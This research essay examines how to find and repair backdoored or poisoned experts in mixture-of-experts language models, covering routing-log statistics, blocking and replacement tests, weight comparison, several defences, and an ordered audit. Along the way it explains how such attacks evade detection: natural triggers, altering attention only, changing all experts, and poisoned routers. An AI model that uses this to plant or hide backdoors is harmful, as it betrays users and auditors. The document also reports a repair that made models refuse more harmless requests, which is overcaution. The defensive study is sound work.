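Bonferroni is often considered too strict, particularly when the tests overlap. There may be little overlap within OLMoE's layers, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that few of its experts often process the same tokens. An exception is a pair in layer 7 that both handle connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore", and appear together 60% of the time. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the share of false positives among the flagged pairs. It would not help much here, because when only one pair stands out, that pair has to meet the same threshold as under Bonferroni.

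Existing sets of harmful queries are much smaller than this. The 520 queries in the MoEvil study averaged 14 tokens each, or about 7,300 tokens in all. An expert with a selection rate of 0.1% would process about seven of those tokens.

#### Why tokens are not independent observations

The figure of 85,000 applies to independent observations, but tokens from the same request are not independent. In the middle layer of Mixtral that Jiang and colleagues examined, consecutive tokens shared at least one of their two selected experts 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 46% for random assignment. In the first layer, the rate was close to chance. *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strength of this effect also differs between models.

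Rare experts are probably more prone to clustering than common ones. Suppose that an expert deals with one obscure subject. It processes 10% of the tokens in the 1% of requests that concern the subject, and none in the others. Its overall selection rate is 0.1%, but the evidence about that rate comes almost entirely from a few requests. If each request has m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between selections on two tokens from the same request, the investigator needs more tokens by a factor of

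$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

In this example ρ is about 0.1, so for requests of 100 tokens the factor is about 11. The investigator would need around 920,000 tokens per group, or 9,200 requests, to detect a doubling in the share of requests on that subject. In the extreme case, where the router selects an expert for either all of a request's tokens or none of them, each request counts as a single observation, and the investigator would need 85,000 requests per group.

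#### Triggered prompts and ordinary traffic

OLMoE's expert 7 is much easier to detect with the trigger. Its selection rate was 1.9% without the trigger and 7.8% with it. By the same formula, an investigator who had triggered prompts could detect that difference with about 730 independent tokens in each group, even when searching all 1,024 pairs.

Now suppose the investigator compares ordinary traffic, in which one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, with traffic that has none. The expert's average rate would differ by 0.00006 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 3 trillion independent tokens per group. OLMoE's developers trained the whole model on 5.1 trillion. Even with enough tokens to make random error that small, ordinary changes in what users ask about would affect the rate far more than the trigger would.

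### Whether a rare selection can raise an alarm

Averages are a poor way to find a brief event, and there is a good argument for watching individual selections instead. A poisoned expert cannot act without being used. If someone replaces expert i by an altered version E′, the layer's output for a token changes by

$$y'-y=g_i\,\big(E'_i(x)-E_i(x)\big)$$

where g is the expert's gate weight. When the router does not select the expert, g is zero, and the alteration has no direct effect on that layer's output. However well the attacker hides the expert, the router must select it at the moment it does its work. If the router hardly ever selects this expert otherwise, the selection is itself a surprising event, and whoever operates the model could flag it as it happens.

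Wang and colleagues motivate their attack with a similar decomposition, which separates the altered experts' contribution to a layer from that of the others. It depends on the gate weight that the altered experts receive and the relative size of their outputs. The dependence on output size weakens the argument slightly, because the gate weight limits the effect only for a given size of output, and an attacker can make the output larger. A change of size 20 with a gate weight of 0.05 has the same effect as a change of size 2 with a gate weight of 0.5. In DeepSeek-MoE, expert 45's output did become much larger when the trigger was present. An operator should therefore not ignore selections with low gate weights.

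The router may also select the poisoned expert only very briefly. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an expert that alters the representation of one trigger token in the prompt can influence the whole answer. Detection might have to rely on only one or two tokens.

#### False alarms if selections were independent

Consider an operator who watches 100 layer-expert pairs, each with a selection rate of 0.0005, or one token in 2,000. If the alarm sounds when the router selects the same expert for r tokens in a row, and selections are independent, the expected number of false alarms in T tokens is

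$$F=T\times100\times0.0005^{\,r}$$

| Selections in a row | False alarms per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million |
| 2 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 12.5 |

A single selection of the poisoned expert is far too common to be a useful alarm, but three selections in a row looks excellent. A billion tokens is ten million requests of 100 tokens each, so if one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, there are 100 triggered requests. An alarm that caught all 100 with about 12 false alarms would have a precision of 89%.

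BadMoE's trigger has only two tokens. Even if both went to the same altered expert, the run of consecutive tokens sent to that expert would stop at two unless a neighbouring token also went there, so an alarm set at three would usually miss the trigger. In some of the OLMoE tests, one of the two altered experts processed neither trigger token. An alarm set at two could catch more triggers, but with 25,000 false alarms its precision would be at most 0.4%.

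The experts in these experiments were also selected more often than the example assumes. The rarest, OLMoE's expert 14, was selected 0.3% of the time, six times the rate in the example. If selections were independent, two in a row would occur about 9 times per million tokens for that expert alone, about 350 times for OLMoE's expert 7 and about 38,000 times for Mixtral's expert 5, so the selection of a poisoned expert in Mixtral would not be surprising.

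#### False alarms in real traffic

Selections cluster, so long runs are more common than these figures suggest. Suppose that after selecting one of the rare experts, the router has a 1% chance of selecting it again for the next token, instead of 0.05%. The number of three-token runs then rises from 12.5 to 5,000 per billion tokens, and the precision of an alarm that catches all 100 triggers falls from 89% to 2%. If the chance is 10%, the number of runs rises to 500,000 and the precision falls to 0.02%.

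Legitimate specialists could easily cause this much repetition. In layer 7 of OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found an expert that handles many non-Latin characters, including Cyrillic and Devanagari letters. The router would almost never select such an expert in English web text but could select it repeatedly in a Russian message. Other experts in the same layer were the router's first choice for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus", every occurrence of "Armenian" and 92% of occurrences of "pills".

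Languages are the clearest case. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls an expert language-exclusive when one language dominates its selections. If such an expert processed every token in a language that accounts for one request in 2,000, its overall selection rate would be 0.0005, as in the example. A billion tokens would include 5,000 requests in that language, and each would set off the alarm. If selections were independent, the expert would produce a false alarm only about once in 8 billion tokens.

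People who write in less common languages or about unusual subjects would trigger most of these alarms. If an operator responded by blocking requests, those users would suffer nearly all the harm from the monitoring.

The operator could reduce the problem by comparing each request with others in the same language. Comparing requests by subject is harder, and the evidence on whether it would help is mixed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that experts serve several domains, but that routers favour an expert for the domains whose specialised neurons it holds in disproportionate numbers. The relationship was moderate, with median rank correlations across experts between 0.37 and 0.67. This suggests that a separate baseline for each domain would explain some of the unusual selections.

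However, Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis of subject matter on a newer model and found that most experts received each type of text roughly in proportion to its share of the data. They think an expert may cover many small, unrelated niches. If so, a baseline for medical text in general would do little to allay suspicion of an expert that responds to both antibiotic names and website passwords.

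#### What such an alarm could still do

An imprecise alarm can still be useful if checking it takes little compute. An operator could automatically rerun each flagged request without the flagged tokens and see whether the answer changes in a suspicious way. If the alarm requires two selections in a row and selections are independent, this would mean 25,000 reruns for ten million requests, or 0.25% more work. Realistic clustering would increase the number of reruns. The operator could reduce the work by grouping alarms that share the same few tokens, because a trigger is a fixed phrase that may recur in otherwise unrelated requests.

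The alarm would be useful mainly for finding candidate triggers. Once an investigator has correctly identified one trigger, they can write as many triggered prompts as they need, and the comparison then takes a few hundred tokens instead of trillions. This could work in a model like OLMoE, which has many experts and low selection rates. It is unlikely to work in Mixtral. Wang and colleagues combined routing measurements with output sizes to separate triggered news items from clean ones in that model, and did little better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.576).

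### Changes outside the experts

A routing log also does not cover the attention modules, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned along with the two experts. Attention processes every token without a router choosing between alternatives, so it has no selection rate to compare. The argument that the altered component must be selected when it acts therefore does not apply to attention.

Wang and colleagues left the routers' weights unchanged, but attention contributes to each router's input vector, so altering attention can still change which experts the router selects, even in the layer that holds the altered experts. Harmless fine-tuning also shifts expert selection, so such a shift is weak evidence of tampering.

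It is uncertain how much of the planted behaviour depends on attention. The behaviour needs the two experts, because restoring them stopped it completely. But forcing the model to use those experts on clean prompts never produced it, so they must also receive something from the triggered prompt in the right form, which the altered attention modules may help to supply.

In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Wang and colleagues altered the same parts of the model but used a stock two-word trigger that they had not chosen for its effect on routing. The trigger produced the insult on 96% of instructions in Mixtral and 95% in OLMoE. This is easy to explain in Mixtral, where almost any prompt will send some tokens to the altered experts, but more surprising in OLMoE, where the router seldom selects low-use experts on these instructions. Training may have led OLMoE to route the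 stock trigger to those experts, or the attention modules may produce much of the behaviour themselves. Planting the same behaviour by altering only the attention modules would show which explanation is right.

If attention alone can carry the poisoned behaviour, an attacker could leave every expert clean, and a search of all the layer-expert pairs would find no poisoned expert. Comparing the attention weights with the original model's would at least show that someone had changed them.

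## Confirming a suspect expert and repairing the model

A high score in a routing log is only a reason to suspect an expert. Clean safety experts and topic experts can score as highly as a poisoned one, and the score does not show that the model would behave better without the expert. To confirm the suspicion, an investigator has to examine the expert itself, or change how the model uses it and see whether the misbehaviour changes too.

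There are five ways to do this, and they predict different results for different kinds of expert:

| Test | Poisoned expert | Clean safety expert | Clean topic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block it | Less harmful output | More harmful output | Worse answers on its topic |
| Force the router to select it | Perhaps more harmful output | Perhaps more refusals | Worse answers on other topics |
| Replace it with a clean copy | Less harmful output | No change | No change |
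| Compare its weights with the original's | Different | Same, unless someone fine-tuned it | Same, unless someone fine-tuned it |
| Run the contributed model alone | Many harmful answers | Few harmful answers | Few harmful answers |

These predictions assume that the test prompts bring out the misbehaviour. If it needs a trigger that the investigator does not know, the first three tests will probably show nothing. Blocking a safety expert that was poisoned in place removes both the poison and whatever the expert still contributes to refusals, so harmful output could rise or fall. Replacing the expert should still reduce harmful output.

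### Blocking the expert

An investigator can block an expert by masking it, so that the router picks another one, or by letting the router select it and setting its output to zero. The two methods can have quite different effects. In the earlier four-expert example, the router gave gate weights of 0.73 to expert 1 and 0.27 to expert 3. Masking expert 1 brings in expert 2 and changes the weights to 0.62 for expert 3 and 0.38 for expert 2. Zeroing expert 1 leaves only expert 3's output, still multiplied by 0.27, so the layer loses most of its usual output for that token.

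The best evidence for blocking comes from BadMoE, where zeroing the two altered experts stopped the planted behaviour completely and zeroing two others did not. There is also support for the prediction that blocking safety experts increases harm, since masking a few of them made clean models refuse less. We can still only infer that blocking an expert like MoEvil's would reduce harm.

A fall in harmful output could also mean that blocking the expert broke the model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few especially influential experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason. A classifier might well judge such output harmless. The investigator should therefore also test the model on ordinary tasks, and compare the results with those from blocking control experts in the same layer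 that the router selects about as often as the suspect. Blocking a poisoned expert should reduce harm much more than blocking the controls, without a matching loss of ability.

If blocking an expert changes nothing, the expert may have little influence. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters in which the experts in some lower layers had almost stopped contributing. Masking all the routed experts in those layers barely affected quality, although the load-balancing figures looked normal. An expert in such a layer could have a large harm contrast without noticeably affecting the answer.

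Blocking one expert can also fail because another poisoned expert has the same effect. Wang and colleagues blocked their two experts together. An investigator who did not know which two to choose would have 523,776 possible pairs to consider in OLMoE, or 32,256 if both were in the same layer.

### Forcing its selection

Forcing is the least reliable of these tests. During training, an expert learns mostly from the tokens that the router sends it, so its output on other tokens may be useless. If an investigator forces a clean chemistry expert onto every token of a thank-you note, the note may get worse. Forcing a clean expert might also disrupt the model's computation enough that it stops refusing harmful requests. Harmful output after forcing is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless forcing control experts does not have the same effect.

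The test can also miss a poisoned expert, as it did when Wang and colleagues forced theirs to run on prompts without the trigger. They kept the number of selected experts and the total gate weight the same, so an obvious imbalance probably did not cause the negative result.

Forcing tokens through a suspect expert makes more sense in a merged mixture, because each expert comes from a complete model in which it processed every token, so few tokens should be unsuitable for it. An investigator could approximately rebuild the suspect contributor's model by making every layer use only that contributor's expert. The approximation would be worse if merging had averaged or replaced the contributor's attention layers.

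### Replacing it with a clean copy

Replacing a suspect expert with a clean copy is usually a better test than blocking it, because the copy still performs the expert's ordinary function. In BadMoE, restoring the original weights of the two altered experts was as effective as zeroing their outputs. Replacement also repairs the model, so an investigator who gets a clear result can keep the change.

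The test requires a trusted copy of the original model, but not a routing log. An investigator who can reproduce a bad answer from a tampered copy of OLMoE could restore half of its 1,024 experts, check whether the bad answer persists, and repeat the process on whichever half contains the cause. If a single expert is responsible, ten rounds are enough to find it. This search method is inferred from the replacement results. It would need more rounds if several experts could each produce the behaviour, and it could fail if the experts depend on changes to the attention layers.

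For a merged mixture, a clean version of a contributor's expert may not exist. The investigator would then have to rebuild the mixture with a trusted substitute.

### Comparing weights with the original

If W is an expert's original weight matrix and W′ is the suspect version, the investigator can score the size of the change as

$$c_{\ell,i}=\frac{\lVert W'_{\ell,i}-W_{\ell,i}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\ell,i}\rVert}$$

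where the double bars denote the matrix's overall magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An untouched expert scores exactly zero. This makes the comparison very good at showing which experts someone changed, and it works without any knowledge of the trigger.

Wang and colleagues used this method to find the two altered experts in a poisoned Mixtral news classifier. Ranking the experts by change in output size worked equally well. However, the size of the change in weights did not distinguish poisoning from harmless fine-tuning. The poisoned model had the larger change in only three of six settings.

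They also tested whether changes in the model's behaviour could distinguish poisoning from harmless fine-tuning, measuring changes from the trusted original on 200 ordinary news items. Guessing would achieve an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measurement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the router's probabilities | 0.427 |
| Change in which experts the router selects | 0.494 |
| Change in the size of the experts' outputs | 0.883 |
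| All three combined | 0.729 |

The routing measurements were useless in this test, and adding them to the output sizes made the result worse. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, output size flagged 55% of the items run through the poisoned model and 1% of those run through the harmlessly fine-tuned one. This is promising, but the test covers one task and one model, and it measures how well individual items separate, not how many poisoned models an auditor would catch.

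An attacker could make the altered experts harder to locate by changing more of them. Wang and colleagues also tried training all the experts instead of two, and their trigger worked on 96% of prompts in Mixtral and nearly 100% in OLMoE. Legitimate fine-tuning of a whole model would also change every expert. Each contributor to a merged mixture has normally fine-tuned a whole model in this way, so a difference between an expert and its base model is weak evidence of poisoning.

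The comparison should also cover the attention layers and routers. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes an attack that trains a poisoned router to send triggered inputs to chosen experts. Comparing only the experts' weights would miss this attack.

### Running the contributed model alone

The simplest and strongest test for merged mixtures is to run each contributed model alone on harmful queries. Kim and colleagues did this with the 520 harmful queries. The poisoned Llama mathematics model scored 96.54 for harmfulness, and its clean counterpart scored 0. For Qwen, the scores were 98.27 and 0.38. The least safe of the eight clean models scored 7.69, so even 20 queries would usually separate the two groups. A poisoned model would give about 19 harmful answers, and that clean model would give one or two.

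This test also works when the poison has almost no effect in the mixture, as with the crude Llama expert described earlier, which was harmful on its own.

A high score does not prove malice, because a contributor may have started from a base model without safety training. The base model's score helps to check for this. If the base model refuses nearly all harmful queries and ordinary mathematics training does not change that, a mathematics version that answers almost all of them needs an explanation. A model with a backdoor could still get a low score by refusing all 520 queries when none contains its trigger.

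Experts in mixtures trained as a whole cannot be tested this way. Each is a feed-forward network in one layer, with no attention layers or vocabulary of its own, so it cannot read a prompt or write an answer. These experts also tend to do narrow jobs. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes them as specialists in particular linguistic or semantic tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, not in broad fields like biology. Investigators are therefore left with blocking, replacement and weight comparison.

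### What worked against BadMoE

Wang and colleagues tried seven existing defences designed for ordinary language models. One of them, BAIT, searches a model for an attacker's intended output and flags the model if it scores at least 0.9. It missed the poisoned Mixtral and OLMoE models, which scored between 0.75 and 0.83. Lowering the threshold would not have helped with OLMoE, because the clean models scored higher than the poisoned ones.

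The other six defences are meant to stop the trigger from working. The table gives the results for the version of the attack that makes Mixtral insult the user. The stock trigger is a fixed phrase from an older attack, planted in the same experts. A language model rated how helpful the answers to ordinary prompts were on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Defence | BadMoE's trigger works | Stock trigger works | Helpfulness with BadMoE |
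|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.5% | 5.89 |
| Delete odd-looking words from the prompt (ONION) | 96% | 36.5% | 5.08 |
| Fine-tune on clean data | 98.5% | 90% | 5.96 |
| Prune weights | 85.5% | 82% | 5.50 |
| Store weights at lower precision | 99% | 97.5% | 5.90 |
| Change how the model picks words | 98% | 94.5% | 5.64 |
| Train the layers to behave consistently (CROW) | 81.5% | 34% | 5.31 |

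None of the defences reduced BadMoE's success rate below 80%. ONION and CROW did much better against the stock trigger, so the choice of trigger explains much of BadMoE's resistance. Wang and colleagues chose their trigger partly because it looks natural, which makes it harder for ONION to detect.

Fine-tuning for longer did not help much either. After three passes over 4,000 clean examples, the trigger still worked 92.5% of the time. A simple explanation is that clean examples never contain the trigger, so training does not penalise the model's response to it. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the altered experts change little because they process relatively few tokens during clean training, but this is not very convincing for Mixtral, where each of these experts processed about a fifth of the tokens.

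#### Removing or avoiding little-used experts

Two further defences use routing directly. They need neither a clean original nor any knowledge of the trigger.

One method removes every expert with a selection rate below 25% in Mixtral or 12.5% in OLMoE. The other ranks the experts in each layer by their use on 100 ordinary prompts, then masks the two least used of eight in Mixtral and the eight least used of 64 in OLMoE. The router then sends their tokens to the best remaining experts. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the insult attack, general helpfulness, and two unrelated tasks (summarising conversations and classifying products).

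| Model and defence | Trigger works | Helpfulness | Summaries (word overlap) | Products classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, none | 100% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, remove experts | 0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, reroute tokens | 18% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, none | 100% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, remove experts | 0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, reroute tokens | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

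Removing experts neutralised the trigger but badly damaged both models. The thresholds equal the average selection rate in each model, so the defence removed every expert with below-average use, which could easily be more than half of a layer. Damage is unsurprising after such broad removal, and it does not show that removing one correctly identified expert would be comparably harmful.

Rerouting looks more practical, especially in OLMoE, but it made OLMoE's summaries much worse and lowered Mixtral's product classification score by 18 percentage points. It also protects only against attackers who use rarely selected experts, which BadMoE does not depend on.

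Wang and colleagues also grouped requests by their hidden states, hoping that triggered ones would form a separate cluster. This method failed when 1% to 5% of requests contained the trigger and became reliable only at 10% or more, which would be an unusually high share in real traffic.

### What worked against MoEvil

Kim and colleagues first tried to counter the poisoned expert with the same method used to poison it. They trained the programming expert to prefer safe answers to harmful queries, and made the routers treat the opening of a safe answer like a programming task. This defensive expert should draw the routers towards refusals.

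| Poisoned mathematics expert in the Llama mixture | Harmfulness without the defensive expert | Harmfulness with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Crude, trained to prefer harmful answers | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Crude, trained to imitate harmful answers | 51.92 | 0.58 |
| MoEvil | 79.42 | 29.81 |

The defence almost eliminated the harm from the crude experts and hardly affected ordinary performance. Against MoEvil, the defended model still gave harmful answers to 155 of 520 queries. The test also favoured the defender, who knew how the attack worked and trained on the same harmful queries as the attacker.

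They then gave the finished mixture safety training, using examples of preferred and rejected answers. To save resources, they trained only the routers. This worked well against one poisoned expert but largely failed when the mixture contained several. The routers can send one poisoned expert's tokens to the three safe ones, but there are fewer safe experts to use as the number of poisoned ones grows, and none if all four are poisoned.

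Training only the routers also leaves the poison in the model, so a later change to the routing could bring the harmful behaviour back.

Letting the training change the experts in layers 8 to 11 worked better, and greatly reduced harm even when two or three of the four were poisoned. It meant training 3,512 times as many parameters, or about 1.2 billion instead of 344,000 based on the Llama model's dimensions. Computing time would rise by a much smaller factor, since the whole model has to run in both cases, but the training needs far more memory.

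If only one contributor is at fault, dropping that model and rebuilding the mixture is probably better than safety training. The standalone test identifies the model to drop, and retraining the routers requires little compute. Safety training makes more sense when a developer needs an unsafe model's abilities.

### Repairing experts, routers or both

The repaired OLMoE model described earlier came from Routing-Aware Safety Alignment (February 2026), which Liang and colleagues developed to make clean models resist jailbreaks. They did not test it on a poisoned expert, but their comparison of repairing experts with repairing routers is relevant here.

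The method starts with pairs of prompts. Each pair has a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. The training then alternates between two stages for three rounds:

1. Find the experts that are more active on the jailbroken versions, about 10% to 15% of each layer. Keep the routers fixed and train these experts to refuse.
2. Keep the experts fixed and train the routers to treat the jailbroken version more like the plain one.

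The second stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_\ell^{\text{plain}}\,\|\,\bar p_\ell^{\text{jailbroken}}\big)$$

where L is the number of layers and p̄ is the average set of routing probabilities for each kind of prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers from OLMoE after training against each of two jailbreaks.

| What the training changed | FlipAttack | DeepInception |
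|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 10% |
| Routers only | 18% | 8% |
| Selected experts only | 100% | 90% |
| Both at the same time | 94% | 92% |
| Experts and routers in turn | 100% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from training the experts. Training the routers alone made the model less safe than before, but this does not contradict the MoEvil result. Kim and colleagues trained their routers to produce safe answers, whereas the routers here were trained only to imitate the routing of a plain request. The routers in a merged mixture could also select clean experts that were already able to refuse.

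After training on three jailbreaks together, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 98% to 100% of jailbroken requests, and Qwen3-30B-A3B to all of them. General performance held up, but both models refused 24% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 17% for OLMoE and 5% for Qwen. The repair did not always carry over to other attacks. OLMoE trained only against FlipAttack gave harmless answers to just 18% of DeepInception requests.

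#### Whether it repairs the responsible experts

Liang and colleagues argue that the selected experts cause the unsafe behaviour. When they restored those experts' original weights in a repaired OLMoE, harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts only reduced them to 92%. But the repair training had changed the selected experts and left most of the others alone, so restoring the others could hardly have undone it. The test therefore shows which experts contain the repair, but those experts may not have caused the unsafe behaviour.

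A more informative test is to copy the repaired experts into the original model and keep its routers. This raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%, so the experts account for most of the improvement. It does not show that they were uniquely responsible, because training randomly chosen experts blocked each jailbreak just as well. But training random experts made OLMoE refuse 34% to 93% of the harmless requests, compared with 12% to 24% for the selected experts, so choosing the right experts seems to matter mainly for avoiding needless refusals.

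The repaired model also resisted an attack designed to steer requests away from the repaired experts. This attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary safety training of all parameters, and 12% after the repair. Liang and colleagues tried only one such attack on one model.

#### Using it on a poisoned model

The method would need some changes before it could repair a mixture like MoEvil's. It requires plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and that mixture refused only 107 of 520. Those 107 might be enough, but they could differ in topic from the requests the mixture answered. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on models with weak safety training.

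For a backdoor, the investigator would need prompts with and without the trigger. The same procedure could then select the experts that respond to the trigger and train them to ignore it. Without the trigger, the model would show no bad behaviour for the training to correct. If the investigator also had the original weights, restoring them would be simpler than retraining.

### An ordered audit

An auditor can start with the tests that give the clearest answers and use routing to narrow the search where those tests are unavailable. The steps below follow that order.

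1. **Compare the files with a trusted original.** Check the experts, routers and attention layers. *Tested:* this located both altered experts in a poisoned Mixtral, but could not distinguish malice from harmless fine-tuning.
2. **Run each contributed model alone.** For a merged mixture, use harmful queries as well as the model's speciality. *Tested:* this clearly exposed all six poisoned mathematics models. It would not expose a model that needs an unknown trigger.
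3. **Find prompts that reproduce the misbehaviour.** Keep them fixed for the remaining steps, along with a set of ordinary tasks. *Partly tested:* standard harmful queries are enough for MoEvil, but no one has shown a reliable way to find BadMoE's trigger.
4. **Use routing to choose suspects.** Compare matched prompts, and log the prompt and the answer separately. *Inferred:* researchers have used such scores to find experts that affect refusals in clean models, but not to identify an unknown poisoned expert.
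5. **Replace each suspect with a clean copy, or block it if there is none.** Do the same to control experts and check ordinary performance. *Tested only with known experts:* both methods stopped BadMoE when its developers applied them to the experts they had altered. Applying them to a list of suspects is an inference.
6. **Repair the model.** Restore the original weights, or drop the contributor and rebuild the mixture. If neither is possible, give the model safety training that can change the experts. *Partly tested:* restoring weights worked against BadMoE, and training the experts reduced harm from MoEvil. Nobody has tried Routing-Aware Safety Alignment on a poisoned model.
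7. **Test the repaired model again.** Include harmful queries, ordinary tasks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For a merged mixture, also vary the number of experts per token. *Inferred:* each of these checks has exposed a problem in some experiment, but no study has run the whole sequence on one model.
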